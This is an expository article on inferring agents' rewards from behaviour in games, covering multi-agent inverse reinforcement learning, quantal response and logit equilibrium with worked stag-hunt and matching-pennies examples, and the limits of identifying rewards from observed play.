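# Separating objectives from errors when inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents in games

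## What is inferred when rewards are read from behaviour in games?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses an agent's behaviour to infer what it wants. The agent may be a person, a company, an animal or a program. A reward function represents the agent's wants by assigning higher numbers to outcomes it wants more. IRL reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave an early statement of the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Multi-agent IRL extends the problem to several agents whose actions affect one another, such as drivers on a motorway.

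Much of the difficulty comes from assuming that agents act optimally. People misjudge distances, forget things and take wrong turnings. An observer who assumes that every act reflects what the agent wanted will mistake these errors for goals, but one who dismisses acts as errors too readily will miss goals the agent really had.

### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a reward to each player for every combination of actions. Game theorists usually call these rewards payoffs or utilities. The stag hunt, which opens the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, is a standard example. Two hunters have lost sight of each other. Each can keep chasing the stag, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare, which takes one. In each cell below, the first number is Row's reward and the second is Column's.

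| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Row hunts hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which gives a probability to each action. A player who is unsure what the others will do can compare actions by their expected rewards. An action's expected reward is the average of its rewards against each thing the other players might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. If Column hunts stag with probability 0.8, Row's expected reward from hunting stag is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, while hunting hare brings 1 whatever Column does. Hunting stag is better for Row if Column hunts stag more than half the time.

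A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The stag hunt has one equilibrium in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. It also has a mixed equilibrium in which each player hunts stag with probability one half, because the two actions then have the same expected payoff. Some games have only mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable choice, so in equilibrium both players choose heads half the time.

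In equilibrium, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Game Theory*, each player's action is the best one given that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. So when play departs from equilibrium, at least one player either chose badly given their beliefs or was wrong about the others.

Most interaction takes place over time, and the usual model for it is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step the game is in some state, and the players' joint action determines each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. On a motorway, the state might be the position and speed of every car, and the actions might be steering, accelerating and braking. Farina (2024), in *Topics in Multiagent Learning*, presents the model as the multi-agent generalisation of the Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent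 acting in a changing environment. A single-agent model has to treat everyone else as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman (1994) made that criticism in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which brought Markov games into machine learning. A driver who brakes because another car has cut in does not fit such a model well.

### From behaviour back to rewards

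In multi-agent IRL, an observer tries to infer the unknown rewards of a Markov game from the agents' behaviour. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the agents, states and actions, how actions change the state, and how heavily the agents discount the future. The observer sees the agents play an equilibrium and looks for reward functions, one per agent, that would make this play an equilibrium. In practice, the observer has only a finite record of states and actions, and must estimate from it both the agents' strategies and how actions change the state.

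Inferring rewards from behaviour in games always requires an assumption about how the agents settle on their strategies. *DIML* (2026) describes multi-agent IRL as inferring rewards under a particular solution concept, meaning a rule for what counts as settled play. Nash equilibrium is the common choice, but there are looser ones. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method that works from recordings alone, needs only a specification of what each agent expects the others to do, and equilibrium is one of several ways to provide it.

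Rewards are hard to measure directly, even in a laboratory. As Nachbar (2023) points out in *Game Theory Basics I*, an experimenter can control the outcomes of a game, such as who receives how much money, but the rewards are in the subjects' heads. Setting each subject's reward equal to the subject's own winnings is a substantive assumption, since it rules out altruism, envy and aversion to risk.

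Nachbar also describes a reading of rewards, standard in economics, that rules out mistakes by definition. On this reading, a reward function summarises what the player would choose, so players always maximise reward. If they choose differently from the model, the modeller has to change the rewards. This reading is coherent and often useful, but taken strictly it means that the driver who cut in must have preferred to cut in. Saying that agents sometimes fail to get what they want requires a reward function that their choices can fail to maximise.

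### Three unknowns behind one act

Suppose a driver on a motorway cuts in front of another car, which has to brake. The driver may have wanted to get ahead and not cared about the car behind. Or the driver may have cared but overestimated the gap, or expected the other driver to slow down and make room. Or the driver may have meant to stay in lane and drifted. The act came from an objective in the first case, a false belief in the second and a slip in the third, but a camera above the road would record much the same behaviour each time.

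Parker and colleagues (1995), in *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, found a similar division when they surveyed more than 1,600 drivers. The answers fitted a typology from an earlier study: deliberate violations of safe practice, errors (typically misjudgements and failures of observation), and absent-minded lapses. Most of what they call errors would count here as mistaken beliefs. Lapses mainly affected the driver who committed them, which suggests that an observer who sees a dangerous cut-in should not give the three readings equal weight. Unlike a roadside observer, however, the researchers could ask drivers what they had meant to do.

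The stag hunt illustrates the same point with numbers. Suppose we see Row hunt hare. Row may value hare at 3, more than the table says. Or the table may be right, and Row may think Column will hunt stag less than half the time. Or Row may have the rewards in the table and expect Column to hunt stag, but choose hare by mistake. Behaviour depends jointly on reward, belief and quality of choice, and a single observation of Row hunting hare is consistent with all three explanations.

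Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define the "planner" as the whole process that turns an agent's reward function into behaviour, including biases and false beliefs. In games it helps to consider beliefs separately, because they concern other agents who have rewards, beliefs and errors of their own. In a stag hunt, if Row knows that Column is careless, hunting hare may be Row's best response, so Column's errors can affect Row's behaviour even when Row makes none. Bergerson's (2021) review of the field, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people can allow for one another's biases and that several agents' departures from good play can amplify each other, complications that don't arise in single-agent IRL.

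Bergerson also separates random errors, or noise, from systematic ones, or bias. A football player who is tired one afternoon misplaces passes, which is noise. Another player has a bias: he gives too much weight to whatever is physically near, and so keeps shooting when a distant teammate is better placed. Random misses tend to scatter, so a long record can show what the player was aiming at. The habit of shooting persists however long the record is, and to an observer it looks a lot like a love of shooting. Quantal response equilibrium, the most used model of error in games, treats errors as noise, with agents choosing better actions more often but not always.

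Artificial agents raise the same ambiguity. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) considers language models playing a repeated game with a partner, and notes that a low contribution could come from giving little weight to others' outcomes, from limited planning, or from discounting future benefits. It is not obvious whether discounting is part of the agent's objective or an error, since an agent may prefer earlier rewards or may be kept by impatience from getting what it wants.

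People routinely infer why others act as they do, and they use more than one kind of explanation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) reports an experiment in which subjects saw short episodes of an agent choosing where to eat and wrote down why it acted that way. They had no information about the agent's tastes and no assurance that its beliefs were accurate. Subjects cited preferences and false beliefs more often than inconsistency over time. A statistical model of the agent agreed with them on the three leading explanations. This is good evidence that the model captures how people judge such cases, but weaker evidence that their judgments are correct.

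The problem matters in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that hand-written reward functions sometimes produce behaviour nobody intended, and that inferring the reward from human conduct is one way to avoid this. A system that does so must decide which acts to count as mistakes. If a driving assistant learns from someone who habitually misjudges gaps, and counts nothing as a mistake, it will infer that this person likes small gaps and will reproduce them. Because most human conduct takes place among other people, the assistant must also work out what the person expected everyone else to do. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone, without assumptions about the planner, cannot determine which acts were mistakes. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the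 economic and machine-learning literatures, Rawat and Rust (2026) report relatively little research on whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

### Identification and accuracy

An inferred reward can be wrong because the observer had too little data, or in a way that no amount of data would fix. In statistics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, under stated assumptions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that identifiability is a property of the model of how agents generate the data, not of the algorithm that later learns from them. Accuracy, by contrast, is how close an estimate comes with the data at hand, and more data of the same kind usually improves it.

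Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the gap with the stag hunt. If the observer assumes Nash play and only ever sees both hunters go for the stag, the observer can infer only that Row's reward from the stag is at least as high as from the hare when Column hunts stag. Row's rewards when Column hunts hare could be anything. One reward function consistent with this gives Row 2 when both hunt stag, 0 when they hunt different animals and −1 when both hunt hare. With those rewards Row would hunt stag whatever Column did, whereas with the rewards in the original table Row would switch to hare if Row expected Column to do so. Seeing both hunt stag more times would not help the observer tell which of these reward functions Row has.

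A reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly may still not be the agent's objective. Rawat and Rust show that, under the standard model of noisy choice, one can always reproduce the behaviour exactly by setting the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it. In general, this reward is not what the agent wants.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, such as not knowing whether the same constant has been added to all of an agent's rewards, which changes none of its choices. The ambiguity in the stag hunt is worse because it affects predictions of what Row will do next. Whether an ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the observer wants the rewards for.

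### Predicting, explaining and acting

One use of inferred rewards is to predict behaviour when circumstances change. If circumstances stay the same, an observer can forecast how often drivers will cut in at a junction next month by counting how often they did so last month, without a reward function. Rawat and Rust cite Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and varied the tax so little that past records cannot show what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to simulate the effect of a lower tax. Such predictions can be right even when the inferred rewards are partly wrong, provided the errors do not affect the predicted response to the change.

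Explaining behaviour is harder than predicting it. To say why the driver cut in, the observer has to correctly separate the effects of reward, belief and error, and two accounts that predict equally well may separate them quite differently.

Inferred rewards can also be used to give advice, train a machine to pursue them, or plan against the agent who has them. Rawat and Rust describe a large-scale success in which Google Maps used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The gain shows that the inferred preferences were good enough for recommending routes, but not that each detour was correctly classified as a preference or a mistake.

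Acting on an inferred reward carries an added risk in games because the other side responds. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) give the example of rangers who infer what poachers want from how they react to the current patrol, then use that to design a better one. Two different sets of rewards can produce the same reaction to the old patrol but different reactions to the new one. Bergerault et al. prove that in some games, an observer who sees only one fixed pair of strategies cannot guarantee a better than even chance of finding a plan within a certain distance of the best one, however long they watch. They also relax the target, so that the rangers need not recover the poachers' rewards exactly, as long as the remaining errors would not change which patrol is best.

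## How does quantal response equilibrium describe noisy choice?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) grew out of experiments on perception, in which psychologists asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, recount that subjects seldom made mistakes when one signal was much stronger, but chose almost at random when the signals were nearly equal. A simple model adds a random shock to each signal's true strength and assumes that the subject picks the signal with the larger total.

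McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied the idea to games, replacing the brightness of a light with the expected reward of an action. In a game, that expected reward depends on what the other agents do, and their choices are noisy too. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each agent's choice probabilities are a noisy response to the others' actual choice probabilities, errors included. A QRE is therefore a fixed point, meaning that applying the agents' response rules to its strategies gives the same strategies back. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such a point always exists.

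Agents in a QRE correctly predict how often the others take each action, as they do in a Nash equilibrium, but they do not always choose the best response. The model therefore does not cover a driver who systematically misjudges what other drivers will do.

Quantal response equilibrium can use many response rules. Goeree and colleagues require only that every action has some chance of being chosen, that probabilities change smoothly with expected rewards, that an action becomes more likely as its expected reward rises, and that better actions are more likely than worse ones. Most applications use the logit rule.

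### Two derivations of the logit formula

Suppose each action a has an expected reward r(a) and its own random shock ε(a), and the agent takes the action with the highest r(a) + ε(a)/λ. The larger the precision λ, the less the shocks affect the choice. With two actions, the agent picks a over b whenever ε(b) − ε(a) is less than λ(r(a) − r(b)).

The logit formula follows if the shocks are independent draws from the extreme-value (or double-exponential) distribution, where the probability of a shock below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Suppose action a draws the shock x. It wins if every other action b draws a shock below x + λ(r(a) − r(b)). Multiplying the probabilities of these events by the density of x gives e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)), where S is the sum of exp(λ(r(b) − r(a))) over all actions b, including a itself. The integral of this over all x is 1/S, so

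P(a) = exp(λ r(a)) / Σ exp(λ r(b)), with the sum running over all actions b.

A QRE in which every agent responds this way is a logit equilibrium. Choice probabilities depend only on differences in expected reward. With two actions, the log-odds of a over b are λ(r(a) − r(b)), which makes the formula easy to invert. Normally distributed shocks would give a similar S-shaped curve, the probit. According to *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010), theorists assume extreme-value shocks because these shocks give the convenient logit form, and have not derived them from axioms about choice.

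The same formula also comes from an optimisation with no shocks in it. Let the agent choose probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σ p(a) r(a) + τ H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

H is the entropy of the strategy. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and greatest when all actions are equally likely. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the strategy that maximises expected reward plus τH gives r(a) − τ ln p(a) − τ the same value for every action. So p(a) is proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), which is the logit formula with λ = 1/τ. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) states this equivalence. The entropy version is common in machine learning, where researchers add entropy terms to stabilise training and encourage exploration.

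### A worked game

The game below is a lopsided version of matching pennies. Row wins by matching (Up with Left, Down with Right) and values one match much more than the other.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, each player mixes so that the other is indifferent between their actions. Column plays Left with probability 0.1, since 9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9, and Row plays Up with probability 0.5. Row's reward of 9 affects only Column's play, not how often Row plays Up.

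For logit play, let U be the probability of Up and L the probability of Left. Up beats Down for Row by 9L − (1 − L) = 10L − 1, and Left beats Right for Column by (1 − U) − U = 1 − 2U. At λ = 1 a logit equilibrium must satisfy both of these equations:

U = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10L − 1)))

L = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2U)))

No algebraic formula gives the solution, but we can find it by iteration. We start by assuming that Column chooses at random, work out Row's response, then Column's response to that, and repeat.

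| Round | L at the start | Up's advantage | Row's response U | Left's advantage | Column's response L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 4.00 | 0.982 | −0.96 | 0.276 |
| 2 | 0.276 | 1.76 | 0.853 | −0.71 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 2.30 | 0.909 | −0.82 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 0.306 | 2.06 | 0.887 | −0.77 | 0.316 |
| Limit | 0.313 | 2.13 | 0.894 | −0.79 | 0.313 |

At λ = 1, Row plays Up with probability 0.894, far from the Nash value of 0.5, because Column's choices are noisy. Column never gains more than 1 by choosing Right over Left, so Column plays Left at least 27 per cent of the time, however predictable Row is. Row would be indifferent if Column played Left only 10 per cent of the time, so Up is much better than Down, and Row mostly plays it.

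This also explains why Row's play changes with Row's own reward. If the 9 falls to 4, the Nash probability of Up stays at 0.5, but the logit probability drops from 0.894 to 0.722. Goeree and colleagues proved that, in games of this kind, raising the reward for Up makes Up strictly more likely under any response rule that meets their four conditions.

The next table follows the equilibrium as precision changes.

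| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 | 0.831 | 0.894 | 0.861 | 0.702 | 0.608 | 0.5 |
| Left | 0.5 | 0.418 | 0.313 | 0.191 | 0.117 | 0.104 | 0.1 |

As λ approaches 0, every term in the logit formula approaches 1 and all actions become equally likely. As λ grows without bound, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria. An action's probability need not move steadily from one limit to the other. Row plays Up half the time in both limits but close to nine times in ten around λ = 1, so an observer can't use distance from Nash play to measure how noisy an agent is.

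Iteration works at λ = 1 but fails at λ = 2, where Column's response keeps swinging between about 0.12 and 0.40 without reaching the equilibrium value of 0.191. Software for computing equilibria uses more reliable methods. Gambit, for example, follows a continuous path of solutions and can report the equilibrium at any chosen λ, as its tutorial *Quantal response equilibria* shows. The failure to converge may also matter for real agents if they learn by adjusting to one another. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) suggests that in some games logit responses converge well only below a certain precision, which would limit how close to Nash play experience could bring the players.

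Logit predictions also depend on how the analyst lists the actions. Suppose the analyst splits Down into two actions with identical consequences, such as Down with the left hand and Down with the right. Each gets its own shock, so at λ = 1 the probability of Up falls from 0.894 to 0.841. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) gives a more extreme example, a coordination game in which splitting a safe option in two moves the predicted outcome to the worse of two equilibria.

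### Error or objective?

At λ = 1, Row plays Down about one time in nine, although Down's expected reward is 0.7 and Up's is 2.8. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the shocks represent. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) describe several possibilities in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

The shocks may be errors in working out expected rewards, perhaps because careful calculation takes effort, in which case every Down is a mistake. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* describes a version in which players with little experience assess their options inaccurately. Precision then measures how much experience players have, so it should rise with practice.

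The shocks may instead be rewards that the analyst left out, such as a passing mood, envy or a taste for safety. Row then never makes a mistake, and plays Down only when an unrecorded reward makes it the better choice at that moment. If each player privately knows their own shocks, and everyone knows how the shocks are distributed, the QRE is a Nash equilibrium of a game with private information. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, say that economists more commonly attribute the noise to variables the analyst cannot see.

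A modeller may also use the shocks only to smooth out abrupt switches in best responses, without making any claim about how agents think. Taken literally, the entropy derivation offers another interpretation, in which the agent likes to vary its actions and will give up some expected reward to do so.

The choice of interpretation matters to anyone who wants to act on Row's behalf, such as an assistant that always plays Up for Row while Column's behaviour stays the same. If the shocks were miscalculations, Row gains about 0.23 per round because it no longer plays Down by mistake. If they were real rewards, Row loses about 0.11 per round because the assistant plays Up even when Row has good reason to prefer Down. Row loses the same amount if entropy is part of the objective. The probabilities of Up and Down were the same in every case, so no one could tell from Row's past play whether the assistant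 would help.

### One equilibrium or several?

The Row and Column game has exactly one logit equilibrium at every precision. Row plays Up more often as Column plays Left more often, but Column plays Left less often as Row plays Up more often. Their response curves therefore slope in opposite directions and cross exactly once.

Zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, also have a single equilibrium once both players' objectives include entropy terms. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, write such a game as one problem in which the first player maximises

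expected reward + τ × (own entropy) − τ × (opponent's entropy)

and the second player minimises it. If there were two solutions, each player could swap their strategy from one solution for their strategy from the other and still be playing optimally. But the entropy term means that each player has only one optimal strategy against any given opponent, so the two solutions must be the same.

Games that are not zero-sum can have several logit equilibria. In the stag hunt from the previous section, hunting stag has an expected payoff 2p − 1 higher than hunting hare, where p is the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag. A logit equilibrium must satisfy p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2p − 1))). Up to λ = 2, the only solution is p = 0.5. At λ = 3, the solutions are 0.071, 0.5 and 0.929. The middle one is unstable because if p starts slightly above 0.5, the hunters' responses to each other raise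 it to 0.929.

Some papers state uniqueness without this restriction. Gonzales and colleagues describe their equilibrium, a version of QRE that adds risk aversion, as "unique by construction" in general-sum games. They argue this from the strong concavity of each agent's regularised objective. Strong concavity guarantees that an agent has one best response to any given play by the others, but not that only one set of responses is mutually consistent. Their own coordination game is a counterexample. When its two matching outcomes are equally good and the agents are risk-neutral, its equilibria satisfy the same equation as those of the stag hunt, so there are three at λ = 3. All three remain if the agents are slightly risk-averse. Virk and colleagues contrast the unique predictions of QRE with Nash equilibrium in similarly general terms, though their own results concern zero-sum games, where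 the claim is correct. Freihaut and Ramponi mention entropy terms as a way to guarantee uniqueness, but in general-sum games this works only when precision is low enough, and how low depends on the game.

A game with only one Nash equilibrium can have several logit equilibria at some finite precisions. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) gives examples, including the prisoner's dilemma.

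McKelvey and Palfrey proposed choosing among equilibria by starting from random play at λ = 0 and following the equilibrium continuously as λ rises. In almost every game, this leads to one particular Nash equilibrium. The stag hunt above is an exception because it is perfectly balanced. If the hare is worth slightly less than 1, the path leads to both hunters chasing the stag. But real agents need not have followed that path. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) notes that QRE are the resting points of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, when several agents use it at once. Agents with the same rewards and precision can therefore settle at different equilibria depending on where they started, and pooling their data can mislead an observer. If half the pairs of hunters settle at a 0.929 probability of hunting stag and half at 0.071, the pooled data show stag being hunted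 half the time, which looks like random choice.

### Why experimental economists adopted it

People in laboratory experiments often take actions that Nash equilibrium rules out, and a single such action gives the theory a likelihood of zero. Logit equilibrium gives every action some probability, so researchers can fit it to data by choosing the λ that makes the observed play most likely. It also often predicts which way people will depart from Nash play. The table compares predictions with averages from experiments that Goeree and colleagues discuss in their 2018 primer.

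| Experiment | Nash | Logit | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, rate of cooperation | 0 | 0.22 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Battle of the sexes, rate of giving way | 0.25 | about 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Price competition, mild | 60 | 128 | 121 |
| Price competition, fierce | 60 | 78 | 69 |

The first two logit predictions use the same precision, 0.4. The pricing predictions are more impressive because their precision came from an earlier experiment on a different game. Two firms each chose a price between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sold one unit. The other firm had to match that price and sold only 0.8 of a unit under mild competition, or 0.2 under fierce competition. Each firm does best by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge the lowest price. But if a rival sometimes sets a high price by mistake, a firm loses less by pricing high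 itself, and that means the rival also loses less by pricing high. Under mild competition, this feedback raises prices to about twice the Nash level. Adding random error to Nash play would miss this effect, because players would not respond to each other's errors.

Group size can have a similar effect. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one person makes a sacrifice. Nash equilibrium implies that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. In the laboratory, that outcome became steadily rarer as groups grew from 3 people to 12. Logit equilibrium accounts for this because each person always has some minimum chance of volunteering, so a large group is more likely to include at least one volunteer.

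Results like these led Camerer, Ho and Chong to propose in 2004 that QRE replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. Haile and colleagues point out that some improvement in fit was inevitable, because QRE includes Nash play as a limiting case and adds a parameter. They also prove that without strong assumptions about the shocks, QRE can fit any behaviour in a single game.

The logit form with one shared λ makes more specific predictions, which sometimes fail. Gambit's tutorial refits data from a 1995 experiment by Jack Ochs, on a game like Row and Column's in which one match is worth four times as much to Row as the other. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up 50 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 20 per cent of the time. In one block of the data, the rates were 52.7 per cent for Up and 36.6 per cent for Left. Both differ from Nash in the direction that logit equilibrium predicts,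 but a λ of about 2.1, which fits Column's rate, predicts that Row will play Up 62 per cent of the time.

The formula also predicts that people will choose more precisely when more money is at stake, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested this in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) and found little support for it. A version of the model that allowed for differences between players fitted their data significantly better.

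## What does logit behaviour in a one-shot game reveal about rewards?

Suppose two agents play the same game many times, choosing independently each time, while an observer records their actions. The observer knows both agents' precision λ and wants to infer their rewards. How much the observer can infer depends heavily on whether they assume Nash or logit play.

### What Nash play reveals

As the stag hunt showed earlier, an agent that always takes the same action reveals only an inequality between its rewards. Many games satisfy that inequality, including some very different from the real one. Freihaut and Ramponi give the rewards below, which also fit two hunters who always go for the stag.

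| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Row hunts hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the real game, both hunting hare is an equilibrium. Under these rewards, it is the worst outcome for both, and there are two new equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare. An observer who relied on these rewards to coordinate the hunters might send them after different animals, and in the real game the one chasing the stag would get nothing. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reverse can happen too. Their example is Chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing and each wants to do the opposite of the other. An observer can infer a game of cooperation from its equilibrium play.

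An agent that mixes between actions reveals more, because Nash equilibrium requires all the actions it uses to have the same expected reward. In the lopsided matching pennies of the previous section, Row mixes while Column plays Left 10 per cent of the time, so Row must gain nine times as much from matching on Left as from matching on Right. The size of either gain remains unknown. Rewards of zero for every outcome would also fit, as they fit any Nash equilibrium. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the whole set of rewards that would make the observed play an equilibrium.

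Estimating this set runs into a difficulty. If Row never hunts hare, hare may be far worse than stag. If Row hunts hare one time in a million, hare must be exactly as good. A record of a few thousand hunts can't tell these cases apart, and Barbara and colleagues prove that in some games no fixed number of observations is enough to estimate the set reliably. The problem becomes solvable if every action in use has a probability of at least some known π. When each player has k actions, the number of observations needed is then of the order of

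(k + ln(1/δ)) / ε² + ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − π)),

where ε is the largest error the observer will tolerate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The first term is the cost of estimating the probabilities, and the second is the cost of seeing every action in use at least once. Up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better. If the agents are only approximately in equilibrium, so that either could gain up to α by switching, the observer needs no such π, but for small ε the number of observations grows in proportion to 1/α. None of this makes the set any smaller. A perfectly estimated set still contains the all-zero rewards.

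### Inverting the logit formula

Under logit play, the log-odds of two actions equal λ times the difference in their expected rewards, so an observer who knows λ can divide by it to get the difference. If λ were unknown, the observer could infer only the product of λ and the difference. In the matching pennies game at λ = 1, Row plays Up with probability 0.894. The log-odds are ln(0.894/0.106) = 2.13, which equals Up's advantage over Down in expected reward, given how Column plays. Column's log-odds of Left over Right are −0.79, which also equals the true difference in expected rewards.

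Logit behaviour reveals rewards because the agents make mistakes. An agent that always takes the best action shows which action is best but not how much better it is than the others. A logit agent takes a slightly worse action often and a much worse one rarely, so the frequency of each mistake indicates how much reward the agent loses by making it.

Nash and logit observers can infer very different rewards from the same record. Suppose Column always hunts stag and Row hunts hare one time in a thousand. An observer who assumes Nash play infers that hare is worth exactly as much to Row as stag, while one who assumes logit play with λ = 1 infers that stag is worth ln 999, or about 6.9, more than hare.

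Mistakes are most useful for inferring rewards when they are neither too common nor too rare. In the table below, one action is better than another by 1, and the observer sees 1,000 choices between them. The last row is the standard error of the inferred difference.

| λ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse action chosen | 47.5% | 37.8% | 26.9% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
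| Error in inferred difference | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | worse action usually absent |

At λ = 0.1 the agent chooses the two actions almost equally often, and dividing by such a small λ magnifies any chance imbalance in the observed choices. At λ = 10 the agent will probably make no mistakes in 1,000 choices, so the observer gets only a lower bound on the difference in reward. The estimate is most accurate when the agent makes a mistake about one time in twelve.

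### What the log-odds leave open

Expected rewards are averages over what the other agent does, and the log-odds do not show how the average splits up. Let x be Row's gain from hunting stag rather than hare when Column hunts stag, and let y be the same gain when Column hunts hare. In the true stag hunt, x = 1 and y = −1. At λ = 3, the hunters can settle at an equilibrium where each hunts stag with probability 0.929. Row's log-odds then give one equation:

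0.929x + 0.071y = 0.859.

Row's behaviour with this partner is consistent with the true values, but also with x = y = 0.859, which would mean that Row prefers stag whatever Column does. The two sets of values predict different behaviour with a partner who usually hunts hare.

Even so, the equation restricts the rewards much more than the Nash inequality, which here is x ≥ 0. If the observer knows that y lies between −2 and 2, then x must lie between 0.77 and 1.08. For Row to prefer hare when Column hunts stag, y would have to be above 12. This may be why Freihaut and Ramponi got better results from logit play than from Nash play when they inferred rewards for a simple coordination game in a simulation with 10,000 repetitions. The rewards inferred from logit play correlated more closely with the true ones and created no new equilibria in which both agents always take the same action. Logit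 play does not rule out such equilibria in general, but producing them can require extreme rewards.

According to Fu and colleagues, inference from a single equilibrium recovers one row of the reward table or a weighted mixture of rows. They propose a stricter standard, "player-agnostic rationality", which requires that, against any opponent, the best result an agent could achieve be nearly the same under the inferred rewards as under the true ones. A single equilibrium is usually not enough to meet this standard.

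Row's choices would not reveal all of Row's rewards even if Row faced every possible partner. Adding 5 to all of Row's rewards when Column hunts stag changes none of Row's choices, because Row gets the 5 whichever action Row takes. An observer who only wants to predict Row can ignore such constants, but they affect what Row would like Column to do. A machine trying to make Column considerate towards Row would need to know what Row would like Column to do, and could not learn it from Row's choices.

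In a game with m actions for Row and n for Column, each agent has mn rewards. After removing the constants that don't affect either agent's choices, 2mn − m − n unknowns remain. Row's play gives m − 1 independent log-odds and Column's gives n − 1, so there are m + n − 2 equations. In a zero-sum game, Column's rewards are the negatives of Row's, so there is only one reward table to infer. Removing the one constant that doesn't affect choices leaves mn − 1 unknowns.

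| Game | Equations | Unknowns, separate rewards | Unknowns, zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 × 6 | 8 | 38 | 23 |
| 6 × 6 | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| 10 × 10 | 18 | 180 | 99 |

Even in a zero-sum game, one logit equilibrium always gives fewer equations than there are unknown rewards, so the observer has to assume something about the structure of the rewards to identify them.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider one such assumption, that an agent's reward is the sum of a part that depends only on its own action and a part that depends only on the other agent's. In a one-shot game, Row's log-odds then reveal the first part up to a constant, because Column's behaviour adds the same amount to the value of each of Row's actions. The second part can't be inferred from Row's choices because it doesn't affect them. The assumption is strong because it forces x and y to be equal, which excludes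 the stag hunt and any other game in which an agent's best action depends on what the other does.

### Linear features and the rank condition

A more flexible approach is to build the rewards from a few known features with unknown weights. A driver's reward, for example, might be one weight times distance gained plus another times the gap to the nearest car. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, work out this approach for zero-sum games. They write the reward for actions a and b as φ(a, b) · θ, where φ lists the d features and θ lists their weights. For any two of Row's actions, a and a′, the logit formula then gives

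(average features of a − average features of a′) · θ = ln(P(a) / P(a′)) / λ.

The averages are over Column's observed play. Column's actions give equations of the same kind with the sign reversed. The equations are linear in θ, and everything else in them is known or can be estimated by counting, so the observer only has to solve a linear system.

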